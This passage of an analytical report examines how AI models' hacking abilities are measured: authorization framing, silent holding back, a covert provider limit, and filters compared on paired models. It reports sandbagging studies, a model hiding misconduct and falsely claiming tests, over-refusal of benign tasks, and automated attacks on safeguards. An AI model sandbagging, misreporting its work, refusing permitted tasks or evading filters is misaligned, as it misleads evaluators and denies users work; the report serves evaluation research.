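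Erdem's 400 runs can't show that the claim of authorization made the models comply, because every run included it. The models might have attacked an obvious practice target anyway. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that open-weight models that decline plainly offensive instructions carried out attacks when the instructions were framed as authorized, but it gives no refusal rate for the plain instructions.

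### Changing the apparent target

The target named in a prompt can also suggest permission, even when the prompt doesn't claim it. An address on the user's own machine suggests a practice system, while a hospital's public address suggests a crime. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, varied the address but kept the target's security flaws the same.

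The researchers built 20 web tasks around organizations in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport. In the simple version, the target was a bare page with one flaw, running on the researchers' own machine. In the realistic version, they added a vulnerable page to a copy of the organization's live website. They could show either version at a local address or at the organization's real one. Nine other tasks sent agents to unmodified public websites, where the agents were only allowed to look around and draft a test plan. Eight models attempted every task five times.

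The table gives the share of runs in which each model refused, with the organization's real address showing in every case.

| Model | Simple page | Realistic site | Planning on a public site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
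| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

The simple pages show how much an address alone can distort a score. Jones and colleagues multiply each model's success rate at the local address by the share of tasks it accepted at the real one, and call the result utility. A raw score is also the product of compliance and skill, but here the two factors come from different conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 got a utility of 13%, which implies that it solved nearly nine in ten tasks when the address looked local. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both GPT models got zero, although most of the models were very proficient at the local address.

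The change from the first column to the second is harder to explain, because one would expect models to refuse more often when the target is more realistic. Five of the eight models refused 85% or more of the simple tasks, where the target was a dummy page, but six refused 5% or less in the realistic setting, where most of the site was genuine.

A difference between the two sets of prompts probably explains this. The prompt for the simple tasks gives the model a role and an address, and asks it to exploit any flaw as far as possible. The prompt for the realistic tasks describes a professional assessment, limits what the model may test, and asks it to find and report flaws. The researchers added the limits to keep the agents on the dummy pages, but the limits also made the request look like ordinary professional work. The task itself also became milder.

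The website changed along with the prompt, so the experiment can't measure the effect of the prompt separately. But a further check makes the website an unlikely cause, because most of the models usually recognized the realistic site as a live system. The researchers stopped the transcripts after the model's first look at the site and asked it whether the target was a live system or a test environment. In the realistic setting with the real address, six of the eight models recognized a live system in 61% to 98% of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 85% of cases and refused none of the tasks.

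When the same site was at a local address, the models recognized it as live in at most 15% of cases. The address strongly affected what they judged the target to be, but whether they were willing to attack it seems to have depended more on the prompt. Only 18 of the 800 realistic runs ended as the researchers wanted, with the agent examining the target, recognizing what it was and then refusing.

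When asked afterwards why they had complied, the models most often cited the limits in the prompt, explicit authorization and the harmlessness of looking around. In the planning tasks, 69% of the explanations also mentioned a defensive purpose, although the prompt gave none. This is grounds for caution about the explanations, since a model asked to justify its actions may give a reason that played no part in its decision.

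### Why the findings differ

The experiments involved models from different periods, used in different ways and behind different safeguards.

| Study | Models | Form of the request | Where refusals came from | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 2024 | Single chat message | The model's reply | Prompts with and without a claim, not assigned at random |
| Erdem | 2024 and 2025 | Agent | No refusals found | None |
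| Jones and colleagues | 2025 and 2026 | Agent | Mainly the model's reply | Two settings with different prompts |
| Saebo and colleagues | 2026 | Agent | Mainly provider filters | Same jobs with and without a context |

The models' ages explain part of the disagreement. The chat models of 2024 reacted strongly to attack vocabulary, and a claim of authorization may have drawn their attention to it. But responses to such claims have not shifted steadily toward either suspicion or trust. The same introductions had opposite effects on Terra and Opus 5.5, both models from 2026.

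The difference between chat and agents probably matters too. A chat model judges a single message, and a claim of authorization may be a large part of it. An agent gets longer instructions, with tools and a format for its answers, and then works through the task in small technical steps, each of which may look routine even when the whole task would not. This would fit the low refusal rates in the 400 runs and in the realistic setting, but it cannot be the full explanation, since five of the eight agents refused at least 85% of the tasks in the simple setting. None of the four studies tested the same request on one model both in chat and as an agent.

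Opus 5.5 may have accepted fewer safe jobs when the prompt explained them because its refusals came almost entirely from a filter rather than from the model itself. Training can teach a model to give weight to a stated purpose or to discount it, but a filter looks for dangerous content and may count a sentence about a penetration test as more of it. Opus 5.5 had refused every proof of concept in the main study, so the safe jobs it accepted here were presumably all analyses, and the course assignment would have cut them from 39 to 27 out of 50. Analysis jobs come without a description of the flaw, so the introduction may have added security vocabulary to a request that otherwise contained little of it.

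A tester therefore can't assume that an authorization framing is neutral, or that it brings out a model's full ability. The same sentence could raise Terra's score and lower Opus 5.5's, so a ranking of the two would partly reflect the tester's wording. Running a sample of tasks with and without the framing would show whether it raises or lowers each model's score.

### Whether an unverifiable claim should count

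These measurements reflect a disagreement about what a model should do when a user says the work is authorized. The claim is usually true in a benchmark, because the tester owns the target, but outside a benchmark the model generally can't check it. Attackers have made such claims in real operations, and a document that appears to prove permission is easy to forge.

A claim is evidence of good faith only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. In terms of odds,

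odds that a request is legitimate after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of legitimate requests with the claim ÷ share of malicious requests with it)

Anyone can claim authorization, including attackers. If attackers make the claim as often as defenders do, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the claim doesn't help tell them apart. If attackers make it more often, the ratio falls below 1. In the student contest, only about 5% of legitimate prompts carried a marker of authorization. Suppose that 10 of every 100 requests are malicious and that half of those claim authorization. Then about 4.5 of the 90 legitimate requests and 5 of the 10 malicious ones carry the claim, so more than half of the claims are false. A model that became more suspicious when it read such a claim would be right on average, but it would also turn away honest testers because they said they were authorized.

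Jones and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably verify authorization. They argue that an agent that refuses all work on live systems is useless to security professionals, while one that believes every claim of authorization is dangerous. They propose that the agent inspect the target and weigh what it finds together with the user's stated purpose before deciding whether to proceed. Agents would always refuse to attack systems in government, healthcare, the power grid and transport, and would always accept obvious practice targets. In all other cases the decision would depend on context, and they concede that most security work currently falls into this group.

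Their results show two problems with the proposal. First, a user who controls the machine also controls much of what the agent sees, and a local address was enough to make the models mistake a live site for a test system. Better inspection might catch that. Second, most of the models that did recognize a live site went ahead anyway, so inspection would help only if developers also trained models to act on what they find. The fixed list also has a drawback, since hospitals and power companies need penetration tests too.

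In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues at the security company Irregular argue that refusal decisions should depend on a request's technical content and not on its stated purpose, because malicious users can hide their real purpose. Their example is a request to collect credentials from cloud storage and erase the access logs. Three frontier models refused it after one introduction and complied after another, although the requested actions were identical.

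Linder and colleagues' framework rates a request on five properties. Two concern harm, namely how much of an attack the model would carry out and how much damage the attack could do. Two concern benefit, namely how much the answer could improve a defender's security and how often legitimate users make such requests. The fifth is the expertise the task demands, which affects both harm and benefit because a skilled answer helps novice attackers as well as novice defenders. Linder and colleagues estimate the danger of an answer from the increase in an attacker's chance of success and the harm that success would cause. The increase depends on how much of the attack the model would carry out and how much expertise it requires.

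The framework does not set a threshold for refusing requests. A very cautious company could accept only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, and another could set looser limits. The ratings can distinguish between requests that look alike. For example, standard lists of attack techniques put making a program start automatically on a Windows computer in the same category as doing so on a piece of network equipment, but the experts rated the network equipment request as riskier, more demanding and less common among legitimate users.

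Ignoring users' stated purpose removes the incentive to lie about it, but it also means that honest users can't benefit from explaining theirs. A penetration tester with a signed contract may need exactly the exploit that a criminal wants, and under a rule based on content, either both get it or neither does. CyberDualEval's scoring also ignores stated purpose, even when the introduction describes a client's test, so Terra's greater willingness counts as a mistake. Someone who believed the introduction would see some of that willingness as an improvement.

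Linder and colleagues also acknowledge that experts disagree about some ratings, that nobody has yet automated the ratings, and that an attacker can divide a job into requests that each look harmless. They suggest that providers give honest professionals wider access after verifying their identity. Campbell has the opposite complaint, that models fail to respect authorization, but he proposes a similar remedy. He wants authorization to reach the model as a signal from the surrounding system instead of as text in the prompt.

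A provider that has confirmed a customer's identity and profession still doesn't know whether a penetration test is authorized, because authorization comes from the owner of the system being tested.

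## Transcript evidence of holding back without an open refusal

The framing experiments counted refusals that a model or provider announced. A model can also hold back without announcing it, by describing an attack instead of carrying it out, stopping early, or submitting weaker work than it could produce. Providers can weaken a model's answer without telling the user.

Programs that count refusals mostly miss such cases. The one that Kassianik and colleagues used on Cybench ignores the text of turns with a tool call, so an agent that keeps issuing half-hearted commands never sets it off. It can also cause failures because it ends the run at the first match, so an agent that pauses to apologize for a failed command may lose the rest of its attempt.

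### From open refusal to sandbagging

The table lists the forms of holding back from the most obvious, an open refusal, to the least obvious, sandbagging. The provider's silent limit comes last because it looks like sandbagging from outside, even though the model may not be holding back.

| Form | What the transcript shows | What would suggest unwillingness, not inability |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The model declines | It names harm as the reason |
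| Late or partial refusal | The model does some steps and declines the rest | It stops where the harm begins, not where the work gets harder |
| General description | The model outlines an attack but runs nothing | It carries out the same steps in a harmless task |
| Early stopping | The model submits or stops with budget left | It continues when the next step looks harmless |
| Openly weakened work | The reasoning or answer mentions holding back | Another run, or a variant that doesn't refuse, does better |
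| Sandbagging | Ordinary-looking mistakes | The mistakes disappear when the test conditions change |
| Silent limit by the provider | Ordinary-looking mistakes | The same weights do better without the limit, or the provider discloses it |

A model that refuses late in a task still leaves some evidence of its skill. *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) describes an agent that researched a person's public background and saved notes, then refused to create a false identity and send a suspicious link. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reports five transcripts in which the model submitted a good answer to a harmful task and only then declined on ethical grounds, which did not affect its score.

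Graders who read whole replies can catch those that give only general descriptions, depending on how they define refusal. StrongREJECT, a rubric reproduced in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), counts a reply as a refusal if it contains no specific information that would help the user. The rubric in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it redirects the user to a safe alternative without fulfilling the request. StrongREJECT's rule would also count a reply as a refusal if it is useless because the model doesn't know the answer. A rubric written for chat may accept an accurate outline of an attack as specific help, even though an outline doesn't retrieve a flag.

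### Describing the attack instead of carrying it out

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an example from hacking tests. Meta compared its coding model, Code World Model, with three other open-weight models from 2025: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model got ten 15-minute attempts at every Cybench task and passed the task if at least one attempt succeeded.

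In some cases, a model described in general terms how to solve a task but did not use its tools to do so. Meta suggests that safety training may cause this. It calls several of gpt-oss-120b's responses possible "soft refusals" and says they may have contributed to the model's score of 0% on the hard tasks.

The zero that gpt-oss-120b scored on the hard tasks is weak evidence of soft refusals. The published percentages imply that there were only eight hard tasks and that the other three models solved one each. Overall, gpt-oss-120b solved the most tasks, 11 of 40, though soft refusals may still have lowered its score.

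The model could operate the tools, since it solved nine of the 14 easy tasks with them. But a model might also produce an outline when it understands a problem in general and has no specific idea how to solve it. Meta could have tested this by fine-tuning the model to comply and checking whether the outlines turned into working attacks. It did not do so for this assessment, but says it plans to include such results in future reports.

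### Stopping early

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which covers tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often called the submission tool without completing the task. The tasks involved AI research, not hacking. An early submission may reflect reluctance, but it may also result from confusion about the tool's purpose or about whether the task is finished.

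A short run is not suspicious by itself, since a model can score well with few tool calls. On the defensive investigations in Kassianik and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5 earned 88.4% of the points with 309 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450. A run can also stop short because it reaches its spending limit. On Cybench, DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10, so the lower limit caused some of its failures. To argue that a model was reluctant, a tester would need a run that ended with budget left, just before a step that the same model readily takes in harmless work.

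### What Anthropic found in its own transcripts

The most detailed evidence that models consider doing weaker work comes from biology tests. For its June 2026 *System Card* on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities: 1,700 from biology tests on a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5, and 500 from cyber tests and 240 from AI research tests on Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic used the helpful-only variant for biology because the ordinary model's refusals could lower its scores.

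An older model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness, or thoughts of any of these. It also gave a second score for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed all nine transcripts that scored above 1 on the first scale or above 3 on the second.

Eight of the nine transcripts came from the helpful-only variant, and so involved biology tasks. In six of these, the variant considered refusing a harmful or dual-use task but decided to make a proper effort. In the other two, the task included getting past a safety screen, and the variant wrote in its reasoning that it should not try too hard at that part. In the ninth transcript, a model rejected a trick that would have made a program look faster than it was.

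The two screening transcripts come closest to showing deliberately weakened work. Anthropic considers the stated motive concerning but isn't sure the work was any worse, because models make similar compromises on this task just to complete it. In an excerpt from this task, the variant told the user that its solution would not defeat modern screening. A model that discloses the weakness of its work is not sandbagging in the full sense, since a tester can see the problem and ask again.

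Anthropic concludes that the variant's hesitation probably had no significant effect on its results, partly because the variant often objected to a task and then helped anyway. In a separate audit of about 1,450 simulated investigations, the variant's actions were less consistent with its stated views than the ordinary Mythos 5's were. Its stated reluctance is therefore a poor guide to how much effort it withheld. But Anthropic's conclusion is a judgment rather than a measurement, because the transcripts don't show what the variant would have produced without hesitating.

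None of the nine descriptions concerns a cyber task. Even if the grader missed nothing, zero cases in 500 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Anthropic repeated the check in September on 300 cyber transcripts from Mythos 5.1 and 500 biology transcripts from its helpful-only variant, and no transcript scored above 1 for sandbagging. The July *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside Anthropic also found no sandbagging, although everyday work gives a model less reason to hide a skill than a test does. In these 2026 documents, the only reported signs of a model holding back on hacking tasks without saying so are the outlines in Meta's tests.

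The earlier check on Mythos Preview shows why the motive for holding back matters. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed twenty of them. In one, the model had obtained the hidden answers to a prediction task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It chose a less accurate one, reasoning that a perfect score might look like cheating. The score understated what the model could submit, but the model held back to hide its misconduct rather than its skill.

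### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic's June card also described a limit that would not have been "visible to the user". It applied to "frontier LLM development", such as building systems to train large language models or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the original passage. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on flagged requests instead of sending them to a fallback model. It would do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations with steering vectors, or applying a small amount of extra training.

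Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). That is a small share of ordinary use, but a benchmark of AI research skills could consist largely of the targeted requests. Critics objected that a tool should either do what users ask or tell them it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

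The objection matters for measurement because a poor answer could have meant either that Fable 5 lacked the skill or that Anthropic had intervened. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that, with the model's other safeguards, even professional testers already could not readily tell whether they were getting the full model or a lesser one under the same name. The failures they reported involved refusals and rerouting to Opus 4.8, which testers can detect in principle, but they could not have detected a hidden limit.

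Anthropic reversed the policy within days. In a statement that Willison reproduced, it said flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cyber requests already did. Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one could target fewer requests and cause fewer false alarms. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized.

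Anthropic's revised card, dated 11 June, still reports that early prototypes of the original design caused repeated failures of reasoning in the model. Anthropic mentions these failures because the model also appeared distressed. A tester who saw such a transcript would probably have concluded that the model was bad at the task. The card says the launched version did not increase apparent distress, but it does not describe what the weakened answers looked like.

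*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organization Forethought, describes the policy as "deliberately triggered sandbagging". Forethought argues that companies should give guarantees about what happens when a model runs, as well as about how they train it. Such guarantees would help testers, who can't rule out a hidden limit from transcripts alone. But the episode doesn't cast doubt on Fable 5's cyber scores, because Anthropic's cyber filters were visible from the start.

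### What each detection method can miss

Reading transcripts, as Anthropic did, works best when the model writes down its reasons. The method also depends on the grader, because a researcher normally sees only what the grader flags. In the Mythos Preview check, the grader misread some long transcripts because it saw them in pieces. These errors were false alarms, so researchers saw them. The cards describe no review of the low-scoring transcripts for missed cases.

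Sandbagging on hacking tasks could be especially hard to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect it. One model, Oak, underperformed on CTFs, mainly by making incorrect tool calls. The team that built Oak expected it to be hard to catch because capable agents often make failed calls and explore dead ends anyway. In the September check, the one transcript that Anthropic's grader marked as strange contained a malformed tool call and then turned into gibberish. Although a single bad tool call looks much the same whether or not the model intended it, a technical fault is the likelier explanation here because Anthropic saw no sign of intent and found nothing similar elsewhere in the sample.

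Repeated sampling helps when a model holds back in some attempts but not in others. Suppose it holds back with probability *h*, and solves the task with probability *s* when it really tries. If the attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − (1 − *h*) × *s*)^*k*

A model that holds back in 80% of attempts and succeeds in half of the others has a 10% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But if something in the task makes the model hold back every time, ten attempts are no better than one. Meta's ten attempts per task could have missed a soft refusal that recurred in all ten.

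Changing the conditions between attempts can reveal such a pattern. Oak underperformed when the description of its tools used four-space indentation and performed fully when it used two. A tester who changed the spacing would have found the hidden skill, but nobody would know in advance to try that. *Propensities Please* (2026) instead changes the apparent stakes, giving a model data-analysis questions either alone or with a note saying that a high score will lead to the removal of some of its capabilities. The version without the note provides a baseline, which is necessary because sandbagging means performing below one's true ability, and the tester may not know what that ability is. This design is harder to apply to hacking, since a request for a working exploit looks like a test of dangerous capabilities even without a note.

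A tester can also compare the model with a variant trained not to refuse. If the variant succeeds where the ordinary model produced an outline or stopped early, the ordinary model probably didn't lack the skill. If both fail, the tester still can't tell whether the cause is lack of skill or reluctance, because such a variant kept some of its reluctance in the biology transcripts. Anthropic's helpful-only variant also came from an earlier stage of training than the final Mythos 5, and the company did not directly compare their performance, though it expected them to be similar.

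Internal activations can reveal what a model leaves out of its text. For the September card, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short plain-language descriptions. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 claimed to have tested a game program, but the descriptions indicated that the model knew it hadn't. The same approach might show that a model knows a better exploit than the one it submits. But Anthropic applied the tool to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so it would have missed a model that sandbagged without arousing suspicion. The readings can also be wrong. In the June card, two ways of measuring whether a model internally recognized a test often disagreed. Outside testers usually can't use these methods on closed models, because the methods require access to the weights.

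Recognizing a test can change whether a model complies. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with this recognition in Mythos 5, one of three versions of the intervention clearly increased misbehavior. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authorization that the model could not verify and in bypassing required approvals. Anthropic interprets this as compliance with requests that the model would otherwise have hedged on or refused. If so, a test that the model recognizes may understate what a user could get with a false claim of permission. The evidence is modest, because suppressing unrelated activations sometimes had effects of similar size on misbehavior overall. Recognition can also encourage compliance. In one of the biology transcripts, the helpful-only variant justified its help partly on the grounds that the task appeared to be a test.

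## The same weights tested with safeguards on and off

Transcripts rarely show how much better a model would have done without its safeguards. Running the same weights with safeguards on and then off measures the difference more directly. Anthropic has released three pairs of models since June 2026 that make this possible. In each pair, Claude Fable is available to the general public and Claude Mythos to vetted organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest two as "the same underlying model", with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable.

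Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a gap between their scores can only come from the safeguards, the test set-up or chance. This makes them the cleanest comparison available, since a gap between models with different weights may also come from training, size or skill. But Anthropic has published few such comparisons for hacking. In its June and September system cards, it gives hacking scores only for Mythos and infers that Fable performs like an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

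### The filter and the fallback

Fable's cyber filter combines a probe with a separate language model that checks what the probe flags. Anthropic trained the filter on examples of forbidden exchanges, on variations that imitate likely jailbreaks, and on attacks from automated red-teamers (programs that try to defeat the safeguards). Anthropic gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because it expects widespread abuse to depend on them. The filter also covers dual-use work, which can serve attackers or defenders, so it blocks some legitimate security work by design.

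API customers can choose whether Opus 4.8 takes over after a block, but some other Claude interfaces always switch to it and record the switch in the session. Testers using those interfaces have to check the session record to learn which model did the work.

The fallback can take over in tests unrelated to hacking. In ProgramBench, an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code. The Batch article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% for Fable 5 on this benchmark, so its score largely reflects Opus 4.8. The compiled programs may trigger the filter. Anthropic later explained that it blocks searches for flaws in compiled code because attackers, who often lack the source code, use that technique more than defenders do.

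A model called Mythos may still have some filters on. Anthropic switched the safeguards off for the hacking scores in its cards, but for one behavioural audit in the September card it ran Mythos 5.1 with every filter on except the cyber one. When that model launched, vetted life scientists could apply to have the biology safeguards relaxed, but the equivalent for cyber was still to come, so some Mythos 5.1 customers presumably still had a cyber filter.

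### How the apparent cost depends on the benchmark

The June card compares Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 on four hacking benchmarks. If Fable 5 performs like Opus 4.8 on such tasks, the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 shows how much the safeguards lower performance for a user who has the fallback switched on.

ExploitBench uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to write an exploit. It can earn up to 16 "flags" for milestones that range from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. In the Firefox test, the model receives crashes from an old version of that browser and tries to write a working exploit, but the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences.

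Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points in 228 open-source projects. It gives the model no hints about where a flaw might be, and grades how far the model gets. The lowest grade is for a crash, and the next is for a write primitive, which lets an attacker write to memory that should be off limits. CyberGym instead gives the model general descriptions of 1,507 known flaws, which the model has to trigger again.

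| Result counted | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in points | Share of Mythos 5's score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 | 90% |
| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 78% | 40% | 38 | 49% |
| OSS-Fuzz: write primitive or better | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 | 44% |
| OSS-Fuzz: any crash or better | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 | 23% |
| CyberGym: intended flaw triggered | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 | 7% |
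| CyberGym: any crash | 99.4% | 95.7% | 3.7 | 4% |

The safeguards are the same in every row, but they appear to lower Mythos 5's score by anywhere from 4% to 90%. The drop is small when a model only has to trigger a flaw that someone has described, because Opus 4.8 does that nearly as well as Mythos 5. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a processor register, an important step towards an exploit, but it rarely went on to complete the exploit, whereas Mythos 5 usually did.

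On OSS-Fuzz, the gap in points is larger for crashes than for write primitives, but Mythos 5 loses a larger share of its score on write primitives. At the top grade, which means full control over what the program does next, Mythos 5 succeeded on 13 targets and Opus 4.8 on none.

In exploit development, the safeguards inconvenience defenders and hinder attackers more than the CyberGym results alone might suggest. The table compares the skill of two models, so it can't show how well the filter works. If Anthropic had chosen a stronger fallback model, every gap would shrink without any change to the filter.

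With the fallback off, the choice of benchmark makes little difference to the score. In its June launch post, Anthropic reported that when it ran Fable 5 on cyber tests in a mode that blocked responses instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, the filter prevented "any progress". If so, the same safeguards would remove 7% of Mythos 5's CyberGym score with the fallback on and all of it with the fallback off. These runs included no attempts to evade the filter, so the results apply to a user who asks directly. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench because the best models solve nearly all of it, so the card has no Mythos 5 score to compare with Fable 5's zero in the Cybench rerun.

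### What the comparison with Opus 4.8 leaves out

The June card gives no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. In it, Anthropic argues that the filter fired consistently in every cyber capability test and that Opus 4.8 takes over when it fires, so Fable 5's performance must be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. Anthropic therefore concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over the older model.

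The most detailed support comes from ExploitBench. Anthropic made five attempts at each of the 41 vulnerabilities in each of two modes, one of which prompted the model to continue when it stopped early. Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of the 410 runs, after an average of 27 of the 300 turns allowed.

With the fallback on, the expected score is

score = share flagged × Opus 4.8's score after taking over + share not flagged × Fable 5's own score

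If Opus 4.8 does no better after taking over than it would from the start, this comes to about 40%, the same as its own score. The three unflagged runs would add less than one point even if Fable 5 had reached every milestone in them, so they do not seriously weaken Anthropic's inference.

The 27 turns before the flag could matter more. During those turns, the user has the full ability of Fable 5, which might read the code, find the fault and plan an attack. In an agent's run, the request that then goes to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, normally includes the work so far, so Opus 4.8 may start from a better position than it would have reached alone. A user whose run ends in a block also keeps the earlier output and can continue with another model. Because 27 is an average, a few runs may have lasted a hundred turns or more before the filter was triggered.

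Flags come late partly because of how the filter works. The testing company 10a Labs, which spent about 20 hours attacking the safeguards for the June card, found that they responded to risky keywords and also to the broader pattern of an operation "once enough pieces appeared together". Waiting for a pattern should cause fewer false alarms, but it lets the first pieces through.

A head start probably helps more on some tasks than on others. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 was weakest at the last step, so early work by Fable 5 would help little. On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 4.8 was already behind at finding a crash, so early work might help more. The launch post suggests that the benefit is small, because Fable 5 made no progress in blocking mode. But a benchmark that scores milestones can miss useful preparation, and 12 refused jobs in CyberDualEval had working files, which shows that other models' safeguards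 have sometimes intervened after the harmful part was finished.

Another omission may make the table's 40% too high for Fable 5 users whose requests pass to Opus 4.8, because those requests may be blocked a second time. Anthropic obtained the ExploitBench scores in the table with all safeguards off, apparently including those for Opus 4.8. Ordinary customers get Opus 4.8 with its own cyber filter, and Anthropic advises those who need it for dual-use work to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. In CyberDualEval, Opus 4.8 refused most proofs of concept and exploits.

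Anthropic's estimate could be too low because of the head start or too high because of the second filter. Testers could measure the combined effect by running Fable 5 from an ordinary customer's account with the fallback on. To isolate the effect of the head start, they could give Opus 4.8 the first 27 turns of Fable 5's work and compare the result with a run that Opus 4.8 does from the beginning.

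### Tests of the filter under attack

The capability tests use direct requests, but a determined attacker would keep trying. For its robustness tests, Anthropic built offensive tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If a more capable model failed, the cause was more likely to be a refusal or a block than a lack of skill. In the equation for a hacking score, success given compliance is high on such tasks, so the result mostly measures the compliance rate.

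An automated attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could retry after being blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

Someone who wanted one of these simple tasks done would have had better odds using Opus 4.8 directly than using Fable 5. The filter mainly restricts access to the skill that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, and these tasks are designed not to require that skill. The 5% completion rate therefore can't be used to estimate how much of Mythos 5's skill at writing browser exploits an attacker could extract.

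### A looser filter and a wider gap in September

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing users at every access level to search for vulnerabilities in source code, but still blocked them from doing so in compiled programs. The September card nevertheless repeats the June argument. It reports that the filter fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests and infers that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8.

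That may hold for the tests in the card, which all reward progress towards an exploit, but it can't hold for every kind of cyber work. Fable 5.1 itself should now answer permitted requests to find flaws in source code, and should perform about as well on them as Mythos 5.1. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker on 24 code files that each contained a known vulnerability. The attacker got no working exploits, but it did get the model to identify the flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic's rules allow.

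The safeguards appeared to reduce exploit development more for Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, although the filter had become more permissive. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of the Firefox attempts, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests, so the gap between scores with safeguards off and on widened from about 80 points to 89. The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 52.4% on the same test. If Anthropic had made it the cyber fallback, as it did for biology and AI research in the behavioural audit, the gap would have been about 46 points.

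The fallback affects behaviour as well as skill. In the same audit, which covered about 720 simulated investigations per model, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with all its filters and fallbacks on. Switching to another model made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the replacement was less well aligned, though it was also less able to help with anything harmful. A study of Fable 5.1's behaviour can therefore partly measure the behaviour of an older model.

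### The cost on ordinary tasks

For at least one pair, Anthropic published both members' scores on the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has 66 technical tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, such as physics simulations, formal proofs and computer-aided design. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

The card's passage on the benchmark doesn't explain the gap. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), reports that a footnote in Anthropic's launch announcement attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If so, over-refusal caused the 5.1-point difference. The benchmark also includes computational biology, which another of Fable's filters covers, so the cyber filter may not be the only cause.

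The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 10 points. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for the difference. The previous pair differed in the same direction on this benchmark, where Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 scored 42%. But Fable 5 scored 44.5% on the public leaderboard, so that smaller gap may be noise.

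If the 5.1 points are about right, they allow a rough estimate of how often the filter stepped in. Suppose that the affected tasks are typical in difficulty. Then

share of runs affected = gap ÷ (Mythos's score − success rate after the filter steps in)

If every affected run fails, the share is 5.1 ÷ 60.9, or about 8%. If a fallback model succeeds on 30% of them, it is 5.1 ÷ 30.9, or about 17%. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 said its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Demanding command-line work may trigger them more often than everyday use, although Anthropic's figure counts sessions and the shares above count benchmark runs.

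Users can mistake this effect for a change in the model. According to paddo, when Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July after a suspension, many users thought it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm took about a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### Fewer blocks in November

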